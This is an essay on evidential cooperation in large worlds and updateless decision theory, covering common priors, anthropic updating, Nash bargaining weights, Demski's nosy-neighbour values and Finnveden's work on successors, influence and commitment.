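A player would choose the last plan before the lottery, but afterwards a clipper would prefer no compromise. The clipper is like the strawberry lover whose machine makes vanilla, except that the clipper has learned what its own values are.

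Harsanyi's lottery is a way of describing what players believe, and it doesn't give them an earlier moment at which they could have made a deal. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players Part II*, he used an example based on a two-person cooperative game to reject the reading that players commit themselves before the lottery takes place. He argued that such games involve "delayed commitment", whereas the usual way of writing a game as a table of complete strategies assumes "immediate commitment".

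### When there is no shared prior

Averaging over the lottery also requires that a single lottery could have produced all the players' beliefs. With two types, there is usually a prior that fits. If clippers think another agent has a 10 per cent chance of being a stapler, and staplers think another agent has a 40 per cent chance of being a clipper, then clippers must be four times as likely as staplers under that prior. With three types, there may be no such prior. Suppose clippers think most other agents are staplers, staplers think most are pinners, and pinners think most are clippers. Roughly speaking, the first two beliefs require staplers to be more common than clippers and pinners to be more common than staplers, but the third requires clippers to be more common than pinners.

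Even when some prior would fit, the agents may not hold it. Suppose clippers have always believed that three quarters of agents are clippers, and staplers have always believed that three quarters are staplers. Each type would have believed this whatever it wanted. If returns follow a square root and stakes are equal, the plan with the best average under the clippers' prior has every agent, of either type, spend 90 per cent of its resources on paperclips. Under the staplers' prior, the best plan has every agent spend 90 per cent on staples, so no single plan is best in advance for both types.

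The updated agents are better off here. Their current beliefs are the same as in the clustered case with *q* = 1/4, so both still expect to gain if each spends 10 per cent on the other type. But they have to know, or at least guess, what the other side believes. Treutlein considers a common prior unrealistic for ECL, at least among humans, and is unsure how far cooperation breaks down without one.

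### Existing as evidence

Treutlein's model has a fixed number of players, and each one knows that it will get some type, so learning which type it got is ordinary evidence. What an agent can infer from existing at all is more controversial. *Your existence is informative* argues that "this planet has life" gives an observer more information than "some planet has life", because there could have been life on other planets but none on this one. Rules for drawing such inferences are called anthropic update rules. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* explains that they turn evidence of the form "I observe this" into beliefs about what the world is objectively like.

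The choice of rule can greatly change how much an agent should give. Suppose there are two equally likely hypotheses: that 90 per cent of agents are clippers and the rest staplers, or the reverse. There are clippers on both, so a clipper that learns only that clippers exist has no reason to favour either hypothesis. It expects half of the other agents to be staplers. But if it regards itself as a random draw from all agents, it becomes 90 per cent confident in the first hypothesis, and the share of others it expects to be clippers is

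0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 per cent.

Staplers reason in the same way about staplers. With square-root returns, each agent then gives less than 5 per cent of its resources to the other side's values, instead of half, and the gain from compromise falls from 41 per cent to about 2 per cent.

An updateless agent that asks how a randomly chosen agent would fare gets the same low figure, for the same reason as before. It gets an equal split only if it doesn't count its own existence as evidence and gives paperclips and staples equal weight on both hypotheses, however few agents want them. An updated clipper would expect to lose 14 per cent from that split. The two standpoints therefore differ here only if the updateless agent gives weight to a set of values regardless of how many agents hold it.

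When the size of the population is uncertain, agents who started with the same prior can even disagree about a coin toss. On one well-known rule, the self-indication assumption, an agent gives more weight to a possible world the more agents it contains in that agent's situation. Suppose a fair coin decided how many agents there would be:

| | Clippers | Staplers |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 100 million | 100 million |
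| Tails | 900 million | 100 million |

A stapler has no reason to favour either result, because there are equally many staplers either way. A clipper is 90 per cent confident of tails. So the clipper expects 8.2 clippers for every stapler, while the stapler expects five.

Finnveden warns that disagreements of this kind could interfere with deals or, more rarely, make them possible. Here the product in his condition must be multiplied by 5/8.2, or about 0.61. For his original deal between clippers and staplers, the product would fall from 1.5 to 0.91, and the deal would no longer be worthwhile for both sides. Both groups have applied their shared rule correctly, and telling each other their estimates wouldn't necessarily resolve the disagreement, since each already knows how the other reasons.

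### How Harsanyi and Selten weight the types

If one type is rarer than another, a bargaining rule has to settle how much that should count against it. In *A Generalized Nash Solution for Two-Person Bargaining Games with Incomplete Information*, Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed a version of the Nash solution for people who are unsure of each other's types. Treutlein adapts it to many players. The solution maximises the product over all types of

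(*xₜ* − *dₜ*)^*p*(*t*),

where *xₜ* is what type *t* expects from the compromise, *dₜ* is what it expects without one, and *p*(*t*) is its prior probability. Both expectations take account of the player's knowledge of its own type.

Treutlein illustrates the weights with an example that has square-root returns and no clustering. Agents of both types believe that any other agent has a 75 per cent chance of being the common type and a 25 per cent chance of being the rare type. The second row of the table follows from his solution, and the other two rows come from applying different rules to the same case.

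| Rule | Resources for the rare type | Gain for the common type | Gain for the rare type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash product, types weighted equally | 23% | 17% | 92% |
| Nash product, types weighted by prior probability | 15% | 23% | 55% |
| Best average over the prior | 10% | 26% | 26% |

Weighting by probability keeps the solution from depending on how finely one divides the types. Suppose half of the common type have green eyes and half have brown, and eye colour doesn't affect what anyone wants or can do. If the two halves counted as separate types with equal weights, their shared interests would get two factors in the product, while the rare type's interests would get only one. With probability weights, each half gets an exponent of 3/8, which adds up to the original 3/4. Treutlein adds that the weights seem fair *ex ante*, because a more probable type can expect to occupy more universes.

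The formal case for this rule is weakest where one's own values are evidence about other people's. Harsanyi and Selten derived it from axioms for two players. Weidner (1992), in *The generalized Nash bargaining solution and Incentive Compatible Mechanisms*, derives the rule from axioms when players' types are independent, but finds that Harsanyi and Selten's own axioms cannot be used when types are not independent, as is the case with clustered types. This matters little in the symmetrical two-type case, where symmetry alone fixes the terms, but it leaves the weights less well supported when clustered types also differ in how common they are.

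The rule requires each type to gain by its own current judgement, so it treats the types as parties who know who they are. It would never impose on clippers the 26 per cent loss that they took under the terms with the best average. But because it combines all the types in one product, it can also favour terms that players would have chosen before they knew their types.

*Bargaining over Contingent Contracts Under Incomplete Information* (de Clippel, Fanning and Rozen, 2020) shows how with an example. A laptop manufacturer and a chip supplier are negotiating over how to divide their future profits. The supplier knows whether its chip will be old or new, and the manufacturer knows whether its other components will be old or new. Each firm thinks the other is equally likely to have old or new hardware, and only the supplier dislikes risk. If the components are old, profits are $12 million with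 either chip. If the components are new, profits are $9 million with an old chip and $15 million with a new one.

Harsanyi and Selten's solution pays the supplier $4 million whichever chip it has. The ordinary Nash solution would give the same payment if the firms bargained before either knew anything about its hardware, because a fixed payment insures the supplier against ending up with the old chip. But a supplier that knows it has the new chip no longer needs this insurance, and brings in $3 million more on average than one with the old chip. Roger Myerson's rival solution pays the supplier $4.5 million if it has the new chip and $3.5 million if it has the old one.

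De Clippel and colleagues model how such firms might bargain by making each other offers and deciding whether to insist on their own terms. As the risk of a breakdown shrinks towards zero, the efficient agreements approach Myerson's solution under fairly mild conditions, and the model rules out Harsanyi and Selten's. Agents in ECL can't exchange offers, so the result doesn't apply to them directly, but it still counts against assuming that agents who already know their types would settle on Harsanyi and Selten's weights, particularly agents who, like the supplier with the new chip, have more to contribute.

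## Whether an agent can disregard its knowledge of its own values

A supplier that doesn't yet know whether its chip will be old or new still wants money, so it can judge a contract from that position. The agent in counterfactual mugging can likewise judge a policy of paying as if she didn't know how the coin landed. Before the toss, the policy has an expected value of $4,950, and she still wants money after the coin lands tails. Disregarding the result changes her probabilities but not her goal.

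Suppose instead that the coin decides what the agent wants. Tails makes it a clipper and heads makes it a stapler. The coin came up tails, and Omega asks the clipper to give up one paperclip. Had it come up heads, Omega would have made 100 staples, but only if the agent would have given up the paperclip on tails. Before the flip, agreeing has an expected value of 50 staples minus half a paperclip. Anyone who likes both would agree. But a clipper doesn't value the staples and a stapler doesn't value the paperclip, so it is unclear whose expected value this is.

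Treutlein has the players in his model judge a compromise after learning their own types, because he wants to allow for players with different beliefs. On whether they should take account of their own types in principle, he refers to two earlier posts: Benya Fallenstein's *The sin of updating when you can change whether you exist* (2014) and his own *UDT is "updateless" about its utility function* (2018), which appeared on Oesterheld's blog. Updateless reasoning can indeed be extended from coins to values, in four steps:

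1. An agent should follow the policy that had the highest expected value before it learned certain facts.
2. Its own values are among those facts.
3. Before learning them, it would have given some weight to every set of values it might turn out to have.
4. So it should now serve all of these values, including those it turned out not to have.

Anyone who pays in counterfactual mugging already judges policies from the standpoint they had before the coin toss. An agent's values could also plausibly have been different, since they came from something like evolution or an upbringing. The weak point is the claim that the agent would have given weight to all the values it might have had. This assumes an agent that cares about several sets of values before any of them is its own. Whether such an agent could exist depends on what it means not to know one's values.

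### Three ways of not knowing one's values

| What the agent doesn't know | Whose expected value it maximises | Was a real agent ever in this position? |
|---|---|---|
| What its fixed values imply | its own | yes, and many people still are |
| Which values it will acquire | its earlier self's | sometimes |
| Which agent it will turn out to be | that of every agent it might be, in a common unit | no |

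A person may be sure that she wants to reduce suffering but unsure whether insects can suffer. Her goal stays the same when she settles the question, so she can sensibly choose a policy in advance that covers both answers. If she later returns to that policy, she sets aside what she has learned about insects but keeps her goal, much as she would if she disregarded the result of a coin toss.

A teenager might expect to end up caring mainly about art or mainly about wildlife, depending on where she goes to study. She is a real agent and can form a view about what her later self should do, but that view depends on what she wants now. If she wants her later self to succeed at whatever it cares about, she will tell the artist to serve art and the conservationist to serve wildlife. If all she wants now is to win at chess, she will tell both to play chess. Unless there are other people to trade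 with, she would ask each to serve the other's values only if she already cared about both art and wildlife. A clipper that has wanted paperclips from its first moment never had an earlier self whose later values were still undecided.

The remaining possibility is to imagine a chooser who might have been anyone. Treutlein describes his players as vessels that any of the types could inhabit. A vessel has no values of its own, so it can't prefer one compromise to another, and in his model only the types have expected utilities. For a chooser who doesn't know who she will be to have a preference, she must be someone like Harsanyi's observer, who adds up the utilities of everyone she might turn out to be.

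Besides a common unit, the chooser needs a list of the agents she might be. If the list includes every possible utility function, it also includes the opposite of each one, so for every agent that wants to maximize paperclips, another wants to minimize them. With equal weights, these opposites cancel out and every policy has the same value. To recommend anything, the chooser must therefore leave out some possible agents or give some more weight than others. Since nobody was ever in her position, a clipper that follows her advice can't defend doing so as keeping to its own earlier plan.

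### Nosy neighbours

An agent that is unsure only about what its own values imply still has to decide in which cases each possible answer counts. In particular, it has to decide whether something it might have valued matters at all if it turns out to value something else.

Abram Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025) raises the problem for AI systems that have to learn what people want. People are about to switch on a superintelligent machine. They have narrowed human values down to two possibilities, puppies and rainbows, and they think both equally likely. Within three seconds of being switched on, the machine will know which is right. Filling the world with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. Making the wrong thing is worth nothing. An updateless machine compares four policies by their expected value before it learns the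 answer:

| Policy | Values count only in the world where people hold them | Values count equally in both worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make what people value | 95 | 95 |
| Make what they don't value | 0 | 95 |

If the values count only where people hold them, the best policy is to find out what people want and make it, so updatelessness does no harm. The last column is for values that also apply to worlds where people hold other values. Demski calls these *nosy neighbours*, a name he credits to a researcher known as Diffractor. In this case, always making rainbows has an even chance of being worth 200, because a rainbow-lover also gains from the rainbows in puppy-world. So the machine will make rainbows even after learning that people want puppies.

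Demski argues that events in rainbow-world can matter to someone in puppy-world, even though only one of the two is real, because the real world can contain good information about the other. Somebody might work out in detail what would have happened there, or simulate it. If mathematical statements are true or false, then mathematics already includes an adequate description of both worlds. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules. Someone who cares what happens in it in the abstract, and not only when a computer runs it, has nosy values. Demski thinks human values may well be nosy, so he doesn't want to rule out the problem by giving such values a probability of zero.

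He proposes treating the two hypotheses as parties to a Nash bargain, in which the fallback is whatever an updated machine would do. This guarantees each hypothesis at least as much as it would get from an updated machine. In the example as it stands, no policy is better for both than making what people value, because value grows in proportion to resources and any extra rainbows mean fewer puppies.

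If value grew with the square root of resources, the bargain would split resources equally between rainbows and puppies in either world, and value under each hypothesis would be 41 per cent higher than in the fallback. The danger would also be much smaller without any bargaining, because a machine that maximised expected value would spend about 55 per cent of its resources on rainbows in either world, and people who wanted puppies would still get plenty of them.

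One commenter saw no need for a bargain. If it makes no difference under either hypothesis which world is real, the commenter argued, there is no point in finding out, and the machine should make rainbows because they take fewer resources. Demski agrees if the even odds are the best description of what people want, but not if people have definite values that they haven't yet worked out. In that case, filling the world with rainbows would be an avoidable catastrophe for people who turned out to want puppies. He thinks the crux is whether one should always maximise one's explicit estimate of expected utility or look for guarantees in terms of one's true values, whatever they are.

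The guarantee means a smaller payoff if people turn out to have nosy values and want rainbows. Making what people value is then worth only 100 to them, whereas always making rainbows would have been worth 200. A person could reasonably accept the smaller payoff to avoid losing everything, but she couldn't justify it by expected value on the original even odds. Demski notes that the policy that results from the bargain is optimal only under a different prior, which he calls "fair" to distinguish it from the "honest" prior he starts with.

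The bargain also fails if any two hypotheses are exact opposites. Whatever one gains the other loses, so a policy that harms neither leaves both with a gain of zero. The product of all the gains is then zero, however large the other gains are. Demski suggests that one might have to bargain within a chosen coalition instead, which brings back the question of which possible values count.

Partners in ECL also have nosy values, but they care about places that exist. A clipper must care about paperclips in regions that staplers control, or the staplers could do nothing for it. Caring about distant places is hardly a defect. Demski calls values without this interest "nice neighbours", and another commenter objected that an agent with such values wouldn't care whether everyone around it was being tortured. But a clipper can care about every paperclip in a vast universe without caring about paperclips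 in worlds that don't exist.

### Staples that nobody wants

The difference matters in the model with two equally likely types and square-root returns, where *q* is the probability that another agent is of the other type. The more the types clustered, the less a chooser who didn't yet know her type gave to the other type, because she counted paperclips only in the cases where she would be a clipper.

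Suppose she counts paperclips and staples equally in every case, whatever she turns out to be. If each agent spends a share *s* of its resources on the other type's values, it adds

√(1 − *s*) + √*s*

to her total. This is largest when *s* is one half, where it comes to 1.41, compared with 1 if every agent serves only its own values. The clustering has dropped out of the calculation, because she no longer asks whether anyone wants what the agents make.

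| *q* | Share for the other type, if values count only where she holds them | Share for the other type, if both count everywhere | Change for a clipper from the equal split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 50% | 50% | +41% |
| 1/4 | 10% | 50% | −6% |
| 1/10 | 1.2% | 50% | −21% |
| 0 | 0% | 50% | −29% |

The last column compares the equal split with no compromise by what a clipper expects from each once it knows its type. In the bottom row, chance makes everyone a clipper or everyone a stapler. If they all become clippers, they spend half their resources on staples even though no staplers exist.

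### Would the other possible agents help in return?

The natural objection is that a clipper has no reason to disregard its knowledge of its own values. It wants paperclips, and the fact that it might have wanted staples doesn't make staples valuable to it now.

A defender of the equal split can reply that the clipper's own values gain if chance produces only staplers, because the staplers then spend half their resources on paperclips. Without the split, there is one unit of paperclip value per agent in the clipper case and none in the stapler case, an average of 0.5. With the split, there is 0.71 in both cases, so the average is 41 per cent higher even if only paperclips count.

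The arithmetic is correct, and it doesn't require the clipper to value staples. But it counts paperclips in the stapler case, so the clipper needs a reason to care about what happens there. It has an obvious one if the staplers exist. Suppose clippers fill one part of a large universe and equally many staplers fill another. The paperclips that the staplers make are real, and a clipper that cares about all paperclips gets 41 per cent more of what it values. The two types are clustered only by place. Half of all agents are staplers, so the top row of the table applies, not the bottom one.

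Such a clipper can also justify the split without disregarding its values. If its choice is as much evidence about staplers as about other clippers, it has a reason to cooperate even from the updated standpoint. The reply is therefore strongest in the cases where the agent least needs an updateless argument.

A large universe makes it more plausible that the other agents exist, since values that an agent might easily have acquired have probably arisen somewhere. It also lets the imagined chooser count the agents that actually exist, though she still needs a common unit for comparing their values.

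It doesn't follow that she should give each set of values equal weight. Suppose the agent had an even chance of becoming a clipper or a stapler, but the universe contains nine clippers for every stapler. If everyone splits their resources equally, paperclip value falls from 0.9 to 0.71 per agent, a loss of 21 per cent, because there are too few staplers to make up for what the clippers give up. Whether an agent gets back what she gives up depends on how many agents hold the other values, and her own chance of having held them is at most evidence about that.

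The staplers don't need to exist if someone predicts what they would have done. Demski describes a version in which Omega, somewhere in puppy-world, simulates what happens in rainbow-world and creates or destroys puppies accordingly. Omega could similarly work out how the agent would have acted as a stapler, and make ten paperclips if that stapler would have helped clippers. If the real clipper and the imaginary stapler reason alike, the clipper's decision to make staples is evidence that it will receive the paperclips. The paperclips would be in its own world, so it doesn't have to care about any other world. But it needs reason to believe that such a predictor exists and rewards this behaviour rather than the opposite.

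If the staplers neither exist nor affect anyone's predictions, the clipper makes its sacrifice for a world that never came about. Demski's earlier essay *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) shows how odd such sacrifices can seem even when only money is involved. Omega asks for $100, as in counterfactual mugging, but then asks again every week forever, based on the same coin toss. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have paid $10,000 for every week in which the agent would have handed over the $100 on tails. Before the toss, each week's bargain looks as good as the first, so an agent that stays updateless about the coin pays every time. Demski suspects that by the hundredth week many people would feel foolish for giving up so much for a heads world "that never was". He expects them to be even more uneasy if Omega uses a digit of π instead of a coin, because the digit could not have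 been different.

Bargaining doesn't remove the difficulty. Demski notes that the branch that gains from counterfactual mugging has nothing to offer the branch that pays, so it is hard to see why the paying branch would agree to that deal in isolation. He imagines it might agree as part of some larger bargain in which it would sometimes gain.

Clippers and staplers could each make something that the other wants, but the staplers would make their paperclips in a world that isn't real. Only a clipper whose nosy values extend to unreal worlds would regard those paperclips as something received in return. The clipper is also worse off in one respect than the agent who pays Omega. Had the coin landed the other way, that agent would have received the $10,000 and been glad to have it, whereas the clipper would have been a stapler with no use for the paperclips.

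A committed updateless agent could accept all this and still make the staples. In the comments on *Geometric UDT*, Demski says that in updateless decision theory probabilities feel more like a "caring measure" of how much an agent cares about what happens in each possible branch. On this view, an agent can keep giving the stapler world a weight of one half, knowing that world isn't real, without being mistaken about the facts. It cares about paperclips there as much as about paperclips here. That would give it a reason to accept the 29 per cent loss in its own world, but the reason would come from values it has now. A clipper that cares only about real paperclips doesn't share those values, and it has no reason to adopt them just because it could have been a stapler.

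## What an agent would have its later self do with new evidence

An agent that judges from the updated standpoint has no reason to adopt values it doesn't hold, but its own values may give it a reason to change how it will decide later. An evidential agent with distant partners might expect to serve its values better by becoming updateless for good, much as the agent in counterfactual mugging would commit before the toss to paying. Finnveden argues in *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* that it would become only partly updateless. It would want its later self to benefit agents whose decisions are correlated with its own at the time of the change, and to ignore others, even some with whom an updateless agent would cooperate.

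### The defector and the updateless successor

Finnveden treats an agent that rewrites itself as choosing a successor. In his example, Alice and Bob each deploy a program to play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where each program can pay $1 to send the other side $10. They can choose between a model that always defects and an updateless one, which uses its maker's prior to work out what the maker should expect if it cooperates and if it defects, then picks the better option. Two updateless programs would almost certainly make the same choice. Alice thinks Bob is equally likely to deploy either model, and she believes her own choice of model gives her no evidence about which one he chooses or what his program will do.

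An updateless program would cooperate on Alice's behalf. There is an even chance that it faces a program of the same model, which will do whatever it does, so cooperating has an expected value of

0.5 × $10 − $1 = $4,

compared with about nothing for defecting. Alice reaches a different conclusion. As she sees it, Bob's program is equally likely to send the $10 whichever model she deploys, so the updateless one would only cost her a dollar. She deploys the defector.

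If Bob is in the same position, he does the same, and neither of them gets anything. Two updateless programs would have earned them $9 each. Somebody designing both programs would choose the updateless model, but Alice controls only one, and her choice is no evidence about the other. (The example is somewhat artificial, since the makers' choices are unrelated while their programs decide almost in unison. This could happen if two people who think very differently had to pick from the same catalogue.)

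The answer changes if Alice's choice is evidence about Bob's. If deploying an updateless program makes her more than 10 percentage points more likely to face one, the extra chance of $10 is worth more than the dollar. If the difference is 50 points, she gains an expected $4. The two updateless programs are equally correlated with each other in both versions, so Alice's decision depends on her own correlation with Bob. Finnveden suspects that this holds generally, and that an evidential agent would want its successor to cooperate based on the correlations the agent had when it made the successor, regardless of the successor's own.

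Alice's ideal successor goes on serving the agents she correlated with, even if it has since learned so much that it no longer correlates with them. An ordinary updating agent would instead look for partners among those it correlates with after everything it has learned. The successor is not updateless in the usual sense either, because an updateless agent would do whatever has the highest expected value by Alice's prior, given that *it* does so. The successor also takes Alice's knowledge of her own values as given, rather than reasoning from a time before she had it. If she is a clipper, who wants more paperclips, she would have her successor make staples only under a deal that looked good to a clipper when she chose.

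Clifton notes in a related discussion that a causal agent's commitments extend only to twins those commitments can affect. An evidential agent can also include distant twins if they correlate with the agent when it makes the commitment.

### Agents who cannot observe one another

There are two ways for agents who can't interact to reach cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma. Alice may cooperate because Bob reasons as she does, or because she thinks Bob can predict her and will reward her. Finnveden is interested only in cooperation through similar reasoning, so he makes a "no prediction" assumption. Apart from Bob's own choice and its effects, nothing that Bob can observe depends on what Alice does. For any such observation O, and any two actions X and Y open to Alice,

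p(O | Alice does X) = p(O | Alice does Y),

where *p* is Alice's prior. The name is a little misleading, because the assumption also rules out Bob seeing Alice's action directly, or seeing anything else that correlates with it. Finnveden assumes as well that agents correlate only because they may be following similar algorithms. He doesn't expect his results to hold for agents who simply start out with unjustified beliefs about correlations.

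Without the assumption, Alice could have a good reason to deploy the updateless program. Suppose each program can detect which kind of program it faces, and an updateless one keeps its dollar when it meets a defector. Alice then expects $4.50 (half of $9) if she deploys the updateless program and nothing if she deploys the defector. The assumption suits distant civilisations better than neighbours, because distant civilisations can't watch one another. It would still fail if they could predict one another in enough detail, and Finnveden suspects that his conclusions would then need many more qualifications.

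### Helping whoever can influence you

So far Alice and Bob have had the same influence on each other, but influence can also run one way. Finnveden imagines Alice, Bob and Carol standing in a circle. Each can pay $1 to send $10 to the player on their right, and before deciding, each hears whether that player paid. To start the game, the organiser gives a randomly chosen player an invented report. (The reports break the "no prediction" assumption and serve only to show how one-way influence could arise.) Each player now has good evidence about what the player on their right did, and so has little influence over that player. Nobody has heard anything about the player on their left, so they still have influence over that player. Each player has a one in three chance of having received the invented report, which weakens the effect, but that chance would be smaller in a larger circle.

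Finnveden then considers a case without the reports but with the same pattern of influence. Alice has an influence of 50 percentage points on Bob, Bob has the same influence on Carol, and Carol has the same influence on Alice. None of them has any influence in the other direction. Each player has two buttons. Pressing a button costs $1 and sends $3 to one of the other two players.

One might expect Alice to help Bob, since he is the one she can influence. But sending him money is evidence that he will send money to the player *he* can influence, who is Carol, and Alice would lose her dollar. If she instead sends $3 to Carol, who can influence her, that is evidence that Bob will help the player who can influence him. That player is Alice, so she gains

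0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50.

Alice therefore helps Carol, although she has no influence on Carol and Carol's money will go to Bob. If all three players reason this way, each pays $1 and receives $3.

The circle resembles Oesterheld's donation circle, except that here anyone can benefit anyone and only the influence runs one way. The chain of influence has to close or continue forever. If Carol could influence nobody, she would have no reason to help Bob, so Bob would gain nothing by influencing her. He would then have no reason to help Alice, and Alice would have no reason to help anyone.

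Finnveden's condition for a deal between clippers and staplers in a large world fits this pattern. One can rearrange its influence term to compare the staplers' influence on clippers with the clippers' influence on one another, and the clippers' influence on staplers with the staplers' influence on one another. The condition can therefore describe either whom each group influences or who influences each group.

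### What evidence about influence is worth

Suppose the players are unsure how much influence they have and can pay to find out. Finnveden adds three buttons, *a*, *b* and *c*, which cost 10 cents each. Button *a* shows whether Alice has complete influence on Bob or none at all. Button *b* shows the same for Bob's influence on Carol, and *c* for Carol's influence on Alice. Each button is equally likely to show complete influence or none, and the three results are independent. Before anyone presses a button, each player commits to a policy that specifies which buttons to press and what to do after each possible result.

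Alice could ignore the new buttons and help Carol anyway, for the same expected $0.50 as before. She could also press *a* and help only if it shows that she can influence Bob, since that influence is her only reason to help anyone. This policy halves what she expects to pay Carol. But her adopting it is evidence that Bob likewise helps only if he can influence Carol, so he would fail to help Alice half the time even when she does influence him. What she expects to receive through her influence therefore falls from $1.50 to $0.75.

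Alice does best to press *c* and help Carol only if Carol can influence *her*. Bob's matching policy is to press *a* and help Alice only if she can influence him. Whenever Alice's choice affects Bob's, he will find that she can influence him and will send the money. She saves half of her payments without losing any help.

| Alice helps Carol | Button fees | Expected payment to Carol | Expected receipts due to her influence | Net value |
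|---|---|---|---|---|
| whatever the facts | – | $1.00 | $1.50 | $0.50 |
| only if Alice can influence Bob | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.75 | $0.15 |
| only if Carol can influence Alice | $0.10 | $0.50 | $1.50 | $0.90 |
| only if both are true | $0.20 | $0.25 | $0.75 | $0.30 |

The last row applies the same calculation to a policy that Finnveden doesn't discuss. It shows that Alice would still be worse off if she also checked her own influence. She gains nothing by making Bob's help depend on whether he can influence a third player.

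The last column includes only the help that Alice's choice makes more likely. If all three players followed the first policy, each would end up with $2, but if they all followed the third, each could expect only $0.90. Someone choosing a single rule for all three would therefore have them leave the buttons alone and help. Each player prefers the third policy because it avoids paying when that player would get the same help, or none, either way. As in the choice of a successor, the best policy for an evidential agent can differ from the best policy for the group.

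Finnveden finds it "quite wild" that agents should investigate who can influence them but take no interest in whom they can influence. To him, this seems close to suggesting that people should go with their first instinct about their own influence and never think about it again. He doesn't think that is quite right, and says he is still puzzled. He also expects the conclusion to fail where prediction is possible. In Newcomb's problem, for example, an agent probably cares whether the predictor is accurate.

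When influence is mutual, the results are closer to common sense. Suppose Alice and Bob can each pay $1 to send the other $3. For a fee, each can also press their own copy of a button that shows whether their influence on each other is 50 percentage points or only 10. Cooperating gains each of them an expected 50 cents if the influence is 50 points and loses each 70 cents if it is 10. If both results are equally likely, cooperating without looking loses an expected 10 cents, while looking first and cooperating only if the influence is high gains an expected 25 cents, minus the fee. More generally, agents in this symmetrical position will pay for evidence that might change whether a deal is worthwhile, if the fee is low enough.

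This remains true if they disagree about what the button will show, provided that pressing it is still an analogous action for both. But they may then do better by betting on the result. Suppose Alice thinks the button has a 10 per cent chance of showing high influence, while Bob thinks the chance is 50 per cent. If both help only when it is high, Alice expects to gain 5 cents and Bob 25, before the fee. If Alice still helps when it is high but Bob helps when it is low, Alice's expected gain rises to 17 cents and Bob's stays at 25. With other numbers, both could prefer the bet. Finnveden regards this as ordinary betting, in which agents with mistaken beliefs lose. He suspects that it requires different priors, not just different evidence.

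The button could reveal influence by giving Alice information about Bob, if she knows which algorithms her decision correlates with but not which of them Bob uses. Alternatively, she may already have all the facts about both algorithms but not understand how to get from them to a probability that Bob will choose as she does. The button would then show what she would conclude if she thought it through. Finnveden warns that this second kind of evidence is much harder to fit into ordinary probability theory, which has trouble with uncertainty about logic and even more with uncertainty about philosophy. Unfortunately, much of the uncertainty about ECL is of that kind.

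### Evidence that preserves expected influence

Alice can't safely use all her evidence about Carol's influence on her, because it will include her own decision. Suppose Alice is 75 per cent likely to help if Carol decides to help, and 25 per cent likely if Carol doesn't. Carol's influence is then 50 percentage points. But given that Alice has decided to help, the probability that she helps is 100 per cent whatever Carol does, so the difference Carol makes is zero. It is also zero given that Alice has refused. If Alice judged Carol's influence this way, she would always conclude that Carol had none, and players who all did this would have no reason to help one another.

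Finnveden's guess is that, under the "no prediction" assumption, Alice can safely use any evidence except her own action and the effects of that action. He shows that such evidence leaves Carol's *expected* influence unchanged. Before the evidence arrives, Carol's influence by her own prior is

p(Alice helps | Carol helps) − p(Alice helps | Carol doesn't).

Suppose Alice is about to see whether some button shows true or false. Each of the two probabilities above is an average over the two results. In general, the averages could have different weights, because Carol's choice could affect how likely the button is to show true. The "no prediction" assumption says that it doesn't, so both averages have the same weights, and one can subtract them result by result:

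influence before = p(true) × (influence if true) + p(false) × (influence if false).

The right-hand side is the average influence that Carol, using her prior, expects Alice to find. For example, the buttons in the circle replace an influence of 50 points with an even chance of 100 or zero. The proof doesn't apply to Alice's own decision, because the probability that she decides to help depends on what Carol does. It likewise doesn't apply to the postal worker's forecast, because the forecast depends on what the other players will choose.

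Evidence of the safe kind can still leave Carol worse off, since she loses Alice's help if it shows that she has no influence. But it concentrates Alice's help in the cases where Carol does have influence, and doesn't predictably lead Alice to neglect her.

An agent that can't bind its later self has to be more selective. Suppose Alice will go on updating, and call her Alice-1 today and Alice-2 tomorrow. Alice-1 wants to help agents who can influence Alice-1, while Alice-2 will want to help those who can influence Alice-2. If a button shows whether Carol can influence both, Alice-1 should press it, because Alice-2 will have her own reason to act on the result. If it concerns only Alice-1, Alice-2 will ignore it. If it concerns only Alice-2, she may use it to help someone who is no use to Alice-1. (It can be enough, however, if two different agents with Carol's values can influence Alice-1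 and Alice-2 respectively.)

Such an agent may even want to avoid information. What Alice-2 learns could make her correlate with new agents and spend resources on them. It could also end her correlation with Alice-1's partners and lead her to stop helping them. Those partners face the same problem, so if Alice-1 lets this happen, that would be evidence that they will too, and then they would stop helping her.

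### Deals made before anyone knows who will hold power

Learning about one's bargaining position can also end cooperation, even if the correlations stay the same. In Finnveden's example, Alice and Bob each have a 50 per cent chance of acquiring power. Each may gain from a deal that if only one of them succeeds, the one who does will also serve the other's values.

Suppose exactly one of them will get 100 units of resources, and the value of what either spends on an aim is the square root of the units used. If the winner keeps everything, Alice has an even chance of getting 10, so she expects 5. If the winner splits the resources equally, she gets about 7.1 whoever wins. Committing to share therefore loses her about 2.9 if she wins, but makes her more likely to get 7.1 if Bob wins. It is worthwhile if it makes Bob's commitment to share at least 42 percentage points more likely.

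Once Alice learns that she has won, she can only lose from the deal. Bob would now like to make it, but he has nothing left to share, so if she updates and hasn't bound herself, she keeps the 100 units. Each therefore has a reason to commit before the result is known. Each also has a reason not to look early, since looking is evidence that the other will look too.

In this case an evidential agent would choose to make itself partly updateless. Alice would want her successor to honour the deal even after learning that she has won, because her choice of successor was evidence about Bob's choice. The successor can learn who won and use that to carry out the deal, but not as a reason to back out.

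How often such deals are available is uncertain. They require agents who can make such commitments and whose situations are reasonably similar when they decide whether to commit. A commenter on *Evidential cooperation in large worlds* calls this a "huge crux" for how common ECL is, and is unconvinced but grants that it isn't totally implausible. No one has a full design for the successor, either. Finnveden thinks it shouldn't be very difficult to stop an agent from misusing what it learns about its bargaining position, but he knows no neat algorithm for this. He is also unsure exactly how a successor should work out whom its maker correlated with.

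### A market for help

Finnveden uses a market to explain why only some evidence is useful to everyone. People enter a room with goods to trade. They start with no money but can borrow any amount without interest, and they must repay it before they leave. If the market works well, each good goes to whoever will pay most for it. What a person will pay depends on how much she wants that good compared with others, and on her bargaining power, which is the market value of what she brought. Since everyone has to repay their debts, nobody can only buy or only sell.

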